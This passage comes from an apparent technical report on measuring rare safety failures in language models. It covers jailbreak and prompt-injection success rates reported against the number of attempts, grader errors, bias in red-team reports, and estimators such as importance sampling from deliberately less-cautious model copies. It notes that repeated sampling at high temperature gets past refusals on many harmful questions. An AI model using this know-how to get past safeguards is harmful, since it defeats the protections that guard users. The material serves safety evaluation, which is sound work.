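Real judges can be much less accurate than this. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published error rates of 17.1% "false safe" and 29.7% "false unsafe" for the language model that grades version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. If these are the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the grader mislabels, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail 29.7% of the time.

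MLCommons explains its scoring with the example of a model that scores 80%, but the correction formula would give that model a harmful-answer rate of about −18%. A negative rate suggests that the grader's error rates, which come from one set of labelled answers, don't apply to that model. MLCommons warns that these error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each comply with half of all attacks and a judge that labels 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A company would wrongly conclude that the second model is safer. The correction can fix this only if the tester knows the judge's error rates for each model.

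Retrying a prompt raises the chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers to the same prompt. A test that tries each prompt 1,000 times and counts it as broken after a single flagged answer would therefore count most safe prompts as broken.

### Failures noticed because they happened

Testers usually report the prompts that triggered a failure, which makes the reported failures look more frequent than they are. Suppose a tester runs 500 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a 0.1% chance of failing on each run. About ten prompts will fail, nearly always only once. If the tester reports only those ten, they will appear to fail about 5% of the time, 50 times the true rate.

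Stopping at the first failure also inflates the estimated failure rate, on average. If a prompt fails 1% of the time, and many testers each repeat it until it fails and then divide one by the number of tries, their estimates will average about 4.7%.

An engineer can avoid this bias by leaving out the runs that led to the report and estimating the rate from new ones. But ten new runs of a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time will almost certainly show no failures, so it is more informative to count failures across all the tester's runs. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give the correct rate of 0.1%. Companies should ask testers how many prompts they tried and how many times they ran each one, including attempts the model refused.

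The same bias can make an ineffective repair look successful. Suppose the true rate is still 0.1%, and the engineer adjusts the repair after each failed test, but the adjustments have no effect. Each test of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one such result in ten tests is 40%. If the engineer reports only that test, the repair will seem to have worked.

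### When two success rates can be compared

A company that ranks findings by how often they occur has to compare success rates that may come from different teams. Chouldechova and colleagues say such a comparison is meaningful only if the rates measure comparable things and each rate accurately measures what it is meant to. They liken comparing mismatched rates to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

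In a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B, one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first samples answers under many different settings, and the second adds a computed string of characters to the request. But the first attack got 392 answers per request, while the second got one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two success rates can't establish which attack is better.

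Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful requests and 49 combinations of sampling settings. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made harmful answers less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above it, which is often enough to produce at least one harmful answer in 49 tries.

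Plain repetition worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak. When 160 unmodified requests were each sent to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

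The prompts, as well as the judge, can cause the second condition to fail. In one dataset, Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests does not establish that a model is dangerous.

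These conditions apply to measured rates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester may only want to know whether a bad behaviour is possible, which a single example is enough to show. Most reports that reach a company show only that a behaviour is possible, so they can support a severity rating but not an estimate of frequency.

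## Experiments that repeat the same request many times

Most safety tests ask a model each question once or a few times. To find out what such tests miss, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five open models and collected 10,000 answers per question from each model. They used no jailbreaks and sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

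| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one try at temperature 0 | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo failed on one question when each was tried once, and on 56 when each was tried 10,000 times. The two results also used different temperatures, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. But with the temperature fixed at 1, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer kept rising for every model as the number of answers grew.

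A question counts towards the right-hand column even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. A question with one harmful answer could have a failure probability anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The 74% is therefore the share of questions that *can* draw a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B, and it doesn't measure how often users would get one. The other 26% aren't proven safe either. By the rule of three, each could still have a failure probability of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 600 incidents a day if users sent 2 million such queries daily.

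The judge's false alarms could inflate these figures, since a single flagged answer is enough to count a question. The result for Olmo puts a rough limit on this effect. Even if all of Olmo's failures were false alarms, the same false-alarm rate would explain at most 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 percentage points. This limit doesn't hold if Llama's answers are harder to judge than Olmo's.

### Why two models swapped places

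Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each failed on 1.6% of the questions when asked each question once. As Angell and colleagues drew more answers, Llama at first failed on fewer questions than Qwen. After about 1,000 answers per question, Llama failed on more, and its final failure rate was ten percentage points higher than Qwen's.

This can happen when one model fails fairly often on a few questions and the other fails very rarely on many. Suppose model X fails 1% of the time on 30% of questions and never on the rest. Model Y fails 1% of the time on 10% of questions, and 0.05% of the time on another 60%.

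| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a failure in 100 tries | 19% | 9% |
| Questions with a failure in 10,000 tries | 30% | 70% |
| Average failure probability | 0.30% | 0.13% |

If users ask all the questions equally often, X gives more than twice as many harmful answers as Y, even though Y can fail on more than twice as many questions. The ranking after 10,000 tries matters for a patient attacker who wants the answer to one particular question. For everyone else the average matters more, so a company choosing between X and Y by counting the questions that ever failed would pick the model that harms more of its ordinary users.

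The number of tries can also affect which jailbreak looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One sets the request in a fictional story and worked on 32% of requests with one answer each. The other keeps rewriting the request and worked on 64% with up to 25 answers each. When both attacks had up to five answers per request, the story attack worked on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may also have lowered its success rate.

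### Small changes in wording

Repeating a question 10,000 times still tests only one wording. In the paraphrasing test mentioned earlier, Angell and colleagues compared 25 rewrites of each question for 309 of their 313 questions. Grok-3, the xAI model that wrote the paraphrases, refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They estimated each version's failure probability by importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration.

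On the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. Qwen's estimate rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. On a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Llama's estimate rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

An engineer who reran the original xenophobia question 10,000 times on Llama would almost certainly see no failures and might close the report, even though a customer who phrased the question differently could get a harmful answer more than one time in four.

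These examples show the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording probably makes less difference. The lowest estimates are too small to confirm by repeating the request, but the researchers did sample the most harmful paraphrases directly and found that harmful answers appeared sooner. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. The worst one for Qwen was "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", which could be read as a question about how prejudice spreads through a society. But real users vary their wording in the same way, so a company can't dismiss the result for that reason.

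### How many runs are enough

Several other experiments used far fewer repeats. Larsen collected 20 answers per request, each labelled as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label, ranging from 18% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 28% for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Much of this variation was between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share fell to 11.4%.

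On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests received more than one label over five runs at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.

Larsen also calculated how many runs a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels for 92.5% of requests. Three answers raised this to 95%, and ten to 98%. Larsen recommends running each request at least three times, and at least ten times before deciding whether to deploy a model.

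That advice suits a tester who wants to know what a model usually does, but it is a poor guide to rare failures. If a model refuses a request 19 times and answers it fully once, the most common label is "refuse", and a tester who never saw the full answer would be counted as correct.

Larsen saw at least one full answer in 454 combinations of model and request. For these combinations, the median number of tries an attacker could expect to need was two. But 20 runs of a request have only a 2% chance of revealing a failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the median leaves out nearly all such failures.

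Broadwater went further, running each prompt up to 100 times. The method, *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, is based on a practice in electronics, where engineers expose components to heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner. It stresses the model by raising the sampling temperature and repeating each prompt. In a calibration phase, Gemma 3N E4B's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1.

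The main phase used 90 new prompts, five from each of the eighteen risk categories, and four models: Gemma 3N, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Broadwater first collected three answers per prompt at temperature 0, much as an ordinary benchmark would, and the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. A longer test then used 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Every model had a smaller share of prompts with no failures in the longer test than in the first.

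This was expected because extra runs can reveal more failing prompts but can't undo a failure already recorded. The estimated rates, such as the 5.4% of harmful answers from Gemma and 1.3% from GPT-OSS mentioned earlier, are more useful.

Raising the temperature was an unreliable way to stress the models. Between 0 and 0.8, it barely changed the failure rates of three of them. The fall in GPT-OSS's rate, mentioned earlier, must have come mostly from a drop in gibberish, which made up 6.1% of its answers at temperature 0, far more than all its other failures combined. A tester who raises the temperature to find harmful answers faster may not find more of them.

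Broadwater reports that the estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) similarly found that most of the rise in jailbreak success came as the number of answers increased from small to moderate. It concludes that moderate sampling is often enough to reveal "most practically observable harmful behaviour".

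This result is compatible with the experiment in which two models changed places after 1,000 answers per question, because the studies measured different things. An average failure rate depends mainly on the prompts that fail often, and these show up quickly. The number of prompts that ever fail also includes those that fail rarely, so it can keep growing for thousands of runs. Fifty runs per prompt may be enough to estimate how often a model insults people, but they have only about a 5% chance of revealing a failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000. That is far too low if one such failure could be catastrophic.

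### Which requests get inconsistent answers

Inconsistency was most common where the harm was least clear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89% of 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models may have been unsure whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful.

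A count of inconsistent prompts therefore mixes failures of very different severity, and many of them may be mild. The result for self-harm is encouraging, but 15 requests with 20 answers each are too few to rule out rare failures.

Repetition also looks less effective to a human reader than to some automatic judges. When Nguyen and colleagues sent their unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B once each, none of their judges counted a success. With 100 answers per request, the judges' success rates ranged from 50% to 100%, but one of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%. Some of the answers that had passed as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. This informal estimate suggests that repetition had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the most lenient judge's 100%. Randomness in the judge also affects the results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026)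 found that the measured success of jailbreak prompts fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when each prompt needed ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count as a success.

None of these experiments measured whether anyone could do harm with the answers. A model can comply fully with a request for a scam email and still write one no better than a criminal could write unaided. To rate severity, somebody has to read the harmful answers and assess what a person could do with them, because the number of runs it took to get them doesn't show how much harm they could cause.

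### Leading models after 1, 10 and 200 attempts

The small open models in these experiments may behave differently from the leading commercial ones. Most published figures for commercial models measure prepared attacks rather than plain repetition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes one exception. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Mythos 5.1, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and the model refused 90.3% of the time.

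That leaves about 59 runs out of 610 without a refusal. The published average doesn't show whether a few requests nearly always got through or every request had a small chance of getting through.

Prompt injection results more often include the number of attempts. The first three rows of the table below come from Anthropic, the fourth from The Decoder, and the last from the technology news site VentureBeat.

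| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 attempts) |
| Claude Fable 5, same benchmark | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% (200 attempts) |

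For both Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.5, the success rate with ten attempts was about seven times the rate with one. For Opus 4.5, going from ten attempts to 100 less than doubled it.

The lowest success rates are based on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

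The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the same kind of attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In the computer-screen setting, extra safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Anthropic's later test of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If this one did too, those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios, so the safeguards may have changed the outcome in only three.

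Counting scenarios that ever failed can also hide a large improvement. Gray Swan built a stronger automated attacker for the 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, 90.93% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. A safeguard that inspects incoming material cut this to 18.21%, but all 40 scenarios still failed at least once, so a count of failed scenarios would show no improvement. For a user whose agent reads one malicious document, the safeguard cuts the chance of a successful attack by about four-fifths.

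The attacker's skill made an even bigger difference. Gray Swan's earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, which resisted it better than Opus 5 did. Both tests used the same number of attempts, so a success rate should be reported with a description of the attack as well as the number of attempts.

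Anthropic also found that none of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself in the stronger test led to a successful attack. Every success came after a safeguard had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 56.87% is a fair measure of the product's risk in that test, but retraining Fable 5.1 would be the wrong way to lower it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. These are its figures for three models released in November 2026:

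| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

As with models A and B earlier, a failure rate measured with one attempt per attack doesn't show how much repeated attempts would raise it. After 100 independent tries of each attack in the chemical test, Astra's failure rate could be from 1.4% to 76%, depending on how evenly its failures are spread across the attacks.

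Gray Swan also ran a public competition from November 16 to 27, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages got past a model's safeguards. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, a participant who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Either most people gave up early or their chances differed greatly, so the 2.8% average is a poor prediction of what a skilled attacker would achieve.

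Companies differ in how much they report about repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Neither Google nor Meta showed how success grew with repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at different numbers of attempts, and testing the unmodified request with the same number of attempts as the jailbreak. Without that comparison, a tester could credit a jailbreak with successes that plain repetition would have produced.

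## Estimating a very low failure rate with fewer samples

When a failure is rare, nearly every run of the prompt ends in a refusal, which adds little to what the tester knows. If the prompt fails with probability p and the tester runs it n times, the typical error in the measured rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

Since np is the expected number of failures, accuracy depends on how many failures the tester sees. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. That requires about a million runs if the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

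If the failure probability p is far below 1/n, a test of n runs will almost always measure a failure rate of zero. Ten thousand runs can't distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 10 billion. At 2 million relevant queries a day, the first would cause an incident about every five days and the second about every 14 years.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a formal statement. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

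Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small to measure by plain sampling. In their version the inputs are random and the model always picks its top-scoring token. A company investigating a reported prompt has the opposite case, with a fixed input and random outputs, but the same mathematics applies to both.

### How importance sampling works

Let P(x) be the probability that the model writes answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if not. The failure probability is the total probability of all the harmful answers:

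p = Σ P(x) h(x)

Now take an altered version of the model that fails more often and writes answer x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average value of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the altered model. A tester can therefore draw k answers from the altered model and calculate

estimate = (1/k) Σ w(x) h(x), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

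The ratio w(x) is the answer's *weight*. If the altered model writes a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can write every harmful answer the original can.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a request, and two of them are harmful. Its true failure probability is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. A tester draws 100 answers from an altered model that fails 40% of the time:

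| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Times seen | Weight × times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 60% | 1.67 | 60 | not counted |
| Harmful answer A | 0.006% | 30% | 0.0002 | 31 | 0.0062 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 | 9 | 0.0036 |

The last column adds up to 0.0098, and dividing by 100 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0098%, very close to the true rate. The typical error of such a test is about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 555,000 runs to be as accurate, and 100 plain runs would have a 99% chance of showing no failures.

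Real answers are much longer, which makes the weights harder to control. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the altered model made each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the answer's weight would be about 1/130. The altered model therefore has to fail more often while otherwise staying close to the original.

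Reweighting does not correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one of the 60 refusals in the example, that refusal would add its weight of 1.67 to the sum, and the estimate would jump to about 1.7%, 170 times the true rate.

### Sampling from a less cautious copy

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful answers. For each model they test, they make altered copies that refuse less often. A mild alteration keeps the importance weights steady but produces few failures. Strengthening it makes harmful answers common, but they may be unlike those the original would give, so the weights vary widely.

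The ideal copy would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original gives them. Every answer would then have the same weight, equal to p, and a single run would give the exact failure probability. Nobody can build this copy directly, because its definition already includes p. Instead, the researchers look for the closest available copy with the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for rare events. They generate answers from copies with randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones as above, and pick the settings φ that minimise

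−(1/k) Σ w(x) h(x) log Q_φ(x)

These settings make the weighted harmful answers most probable. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the 313 questions, then used the same copy for all 313.

They also limit how far the copy can stray from the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities at each token, and they can let the original take over after the opening tokens. Tokens that the original writes have a ratio of exactly 1, so only the opening affects the weight. This suits refusals, since a model's first few words often determine whether it will refuse.

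Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against the failure rates from their 10,000 plain answers per question. With 1,000 answers from the altered copy, most estimates agreed closely with those rates. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate failure probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, a tester who took 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

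They also tried the method on harmless but leading questions, measuring how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was the rarer failure.

The comparison covers only part of the range of estimates, because the researchers left out questions for which 10,000 plain answers contained no failure. The lowest rate they could check against was therefore 1 in 10,000, based on a single harmful answer. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 leave a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some published estimates are far lower. For the question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated failure probability is 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen 2.5 7B. But Qwen had an estimated 14% chance of giving a harmful answer to one paraphrase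 of that question, so the zero more likely reflects a gap in the sample than a model that cannot fail.

### Failures that the altered model misses

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any visible sign of error. Suppose a different altered model in the earlier example gives harmful answer A 39.99% of the time and harmful answer B only 0.01% of the time. It still fails 40% of the time, but the weight of B is now 0.4. If each test consists of 100 runs, B never appears in 99 out of 100 tests, and the estimate from those tests is about 40% too low. In the remaining test, B appears once and the estimate is about 40 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester who repeated the test a few times would probably get much the same underestimate each time and find the agreement reassuring.

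Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. They split the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

N is the number of samples, and r is the share of the altered model's answers that are failures. χ² measures how unevenly the altered model boosts the different failures, and is zero if the model multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. For the first altered model in the example, the part due to scarce failures is 1.5 and the part due to uneven weights is 0.3. For the model that almost never gives answer B, they are 1.5 and about 1,600. Counting how often an altered model fails therefore isn't enough to show that it is good for estimating the failure rate.

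Their own method, iterative unalignment, trains a copy of the model in small steps. Each step rewards a signal associated with the failure and penalises departures from the original model. The penalty increases if the weights on the latest batch of answers become too uneven. The method can start without examples of the failure. Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues' approach needs such examples, and that collecting them for a very rare failure is already most of the problem.

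They tested 319 events on two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In most of these events, a particular word, such as "Sorceress", appeared in the next 10 to 50 tokens. The events have little to do with safety, but a word's chance of appearing can be calculated accurately and independently from the model's next-token probabilities, even when it is as low as one in a billion. This let them check their estimates at much lower rates than they could for harmful answers.

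The method was tested on words with between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of appearing in 50 tokens of GPT-2 text. It needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling. In a comparable test with 10 tokens, it needed about four times as many samples for Gemma-2 as for GPT-2.

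An estimate within a factor of ten of the true rate is often good enough for triage. If the estimate is 1 in 10 million and 2 million relevant queries arrive each day, the expected rate is between one incident every 50 days and two a day. Even at two a day, the failure is much less frequent than one that causes 2,000 incidents a day.

The gain shrinks quickly for events that are more common or more complicated. When the event was three particular words appearing in order, the method used 35 times less compute than plain sampling at a probability of about 1 in 800,000. At a probability of 0.26%, it used about 60 times more, because plain sampling needed few samples and the copy still had to be trained. A company should therefore run a prompt a few thousand times before trying anything more elaborate.

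Harmful advice is also harder to target than a single word. The training signal for a word is the probability of that word, but someone would have to design a signal for harmful advice that covers every form it could take. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless answers. If the signal leaves out one kind of harmful answer, the copy will rarely produce that kind, and the weights of the answers it does produce won't show this omission.

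*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that doesn't require building an altered model. It starts with one answer, cuts it off at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to a score, so that repeated edits drift towards unusual text, and corrects for the drift afterwards. Dorman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a very small model that writes children's stories would produce text that is hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word events, it was accurate for moderately rare words but found no examples of words rarer than about 1 in 100,000. A series of small edits can easily fail to reach a rare kind of answer that has little in common with the starting text.

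### Giving more tries to promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics that uses only the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to sort them into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

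Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01. After a few words, two have begun to help and 98 have begun to refuse. The software might continue with 50 answers in each group. The 50 helpful ones share a total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the 50 refusals share 0.98. If five of the helpful answers are harmful and none of the refusals are, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Plain sampling would have finished each of the two original helpful answers only once. If each had a 10% chance of being harmful, plain sampling would have missed the failure 81% of the time.

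The estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one opening, about 1 in 80,000 stories was toxic, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The best grouping used the model's internal state early in the story and a toxicity score of the text later, and it was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. Random grouping was even less efficient than using the toxicity score throughout.

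Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the failure rate. The more practical benefit is that the method estimated a rate of zero in only about 3% of tests, whereas plain sampling with the same number of samples would do so about 84% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both methods 1,024 samples per estimate and repeated each estimate five times. The last column shows the standard deviation that plain sampling would have with the same number of samples.

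| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 plain runs | Weighted ensemble | Angell and colleagues | Spread of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 1.79% ± 0.63 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 2.13% ± 0.72 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.57% ± 0.13 | ± 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble was closer to the reference rate each time. But for the two more common failures, its results varied about as much as plain sampling's would have, so it didn't meaningfully reduce the number of samples needed. It showed an advantage only for the rarest failure, and five repeats are too few to measure that advantage well. The altered copy's low estimates in the first two rows are consistent with under-coverage, although Liu and colleagues ran the rival method themselves and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would.

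Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when a company changes its definition of harm. The researchers generated toxic stories using one toxicity threshold and then lowered it, which made toxic stories between six and seven times as common. Estimates from the old weighted samples, with groups based on the model's internal state, were within about 2% of the new rate. Reusing samples from the altered copy gave an estimate 58% too low, because the copy had learned to produce only what counted as toxic under the old definition. A company that revises its usage policy could therefore rescore its existing weighted samples, but would have to build a new altered copy.

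### Estimating from a model's internal state

All the methods so far have to produce at least one example of the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. But the outputs behave like random numbers, so the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

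They therefore also tried estimating the probability from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. One of their methods records the activations for n random inputs, splits each set into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes the two parts vary independently. On transformers with one, two and four layers, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000, this method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling over the inputs did better still.

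Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace the recombination with a search in stages, on the same three models. They fit a statistical distribution to the activations and draw points from it. At each stage they discard the points furthest from producing the target token, copy the rest and move the copies at random, without letting any move further from producing the token than that stage's cutoff. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. For example, nine stages that each keep one point in ten give a probability of one in a billion.

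On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. The staged search was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method performed best depended on how the researchers scored the errors. Wu and Hilton had used a score that penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and the recombination method performed best on that score. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, the staged search performed best on two of the models and tied for best on the third.

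The choice of score also matters for severity ratings. For a failure that could kill many people, an estimate ten times too low could lead a company to release the model, while one ten times too high may waste some engineers' time. An estimator that tends to err on the high side may therefore be the better choice, even if it is less accurate on average. For everyday failures, the same bias would fill the queue with problems that don't deserve priority.

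The staged search can also find activations that no actual text would produce, and the accuracy of its result depends on the distribution fitted at the start. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and warn against treating them as safety guarantees. Their tests covered only single tokens from very small models, not longer outputs such as a paragraph of dangerous advice.

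### Who can use these methods

Importance sampling requires the probability that the original model would have written each answer. The methods of Angell and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues also require the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to make an altered copy. The activation methods require access to the model's internals. Weighted ensemble sampling needs none of this if the tester groups the answers by a harm score, but the tester must still be able to pause an answer and continue it several times. That version also did worse than plain sampling on the toxic stories.

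Anyone can meet these requirements for a model with downloadable weights, but for a closed commercial model, usually only the company that runs it can. An outside tester who finds a failure through a chatbot can repeat the prompt and count the failures, but normally can't estimate a rate as low as one in a million.

Companies would be applying the methods well beyond what researchers have tested. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to models that reason before answering, by including the reasoning in the weight, but they didn't try it. Small differences would multiply over many more tokens in a long chain of reasoning. For a conversation with several turns, the tester would also have to simulate the user's replies.

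Outside testers can still improve a company's estimate by including the full harmful answer in their report. The company can then calculate the answer's weight from how likely the original model and the altered copy are to write it. If that weight is far larger than the weights of the failures in the company's own sample, the altered copy is probably missing failures of that kind, and the estimate is probably too low.

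## Forecasting failures across millions of new queries

A company can estimate one prompt's failure probability by repeating the prompt or by importance sampling. But after release, most of the queries a product receives will be ones nobody has tested. Because these far outnumber the test queries, a few will probably be riskier than anything in the test set.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast how risky those queries will be. They measure the failure probability of each test query and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. This can work even if the model refused every test query, because a query that fails once in 1,000 tries is more informative than one that fails once in a billion. They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

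- *Worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among the n queries.
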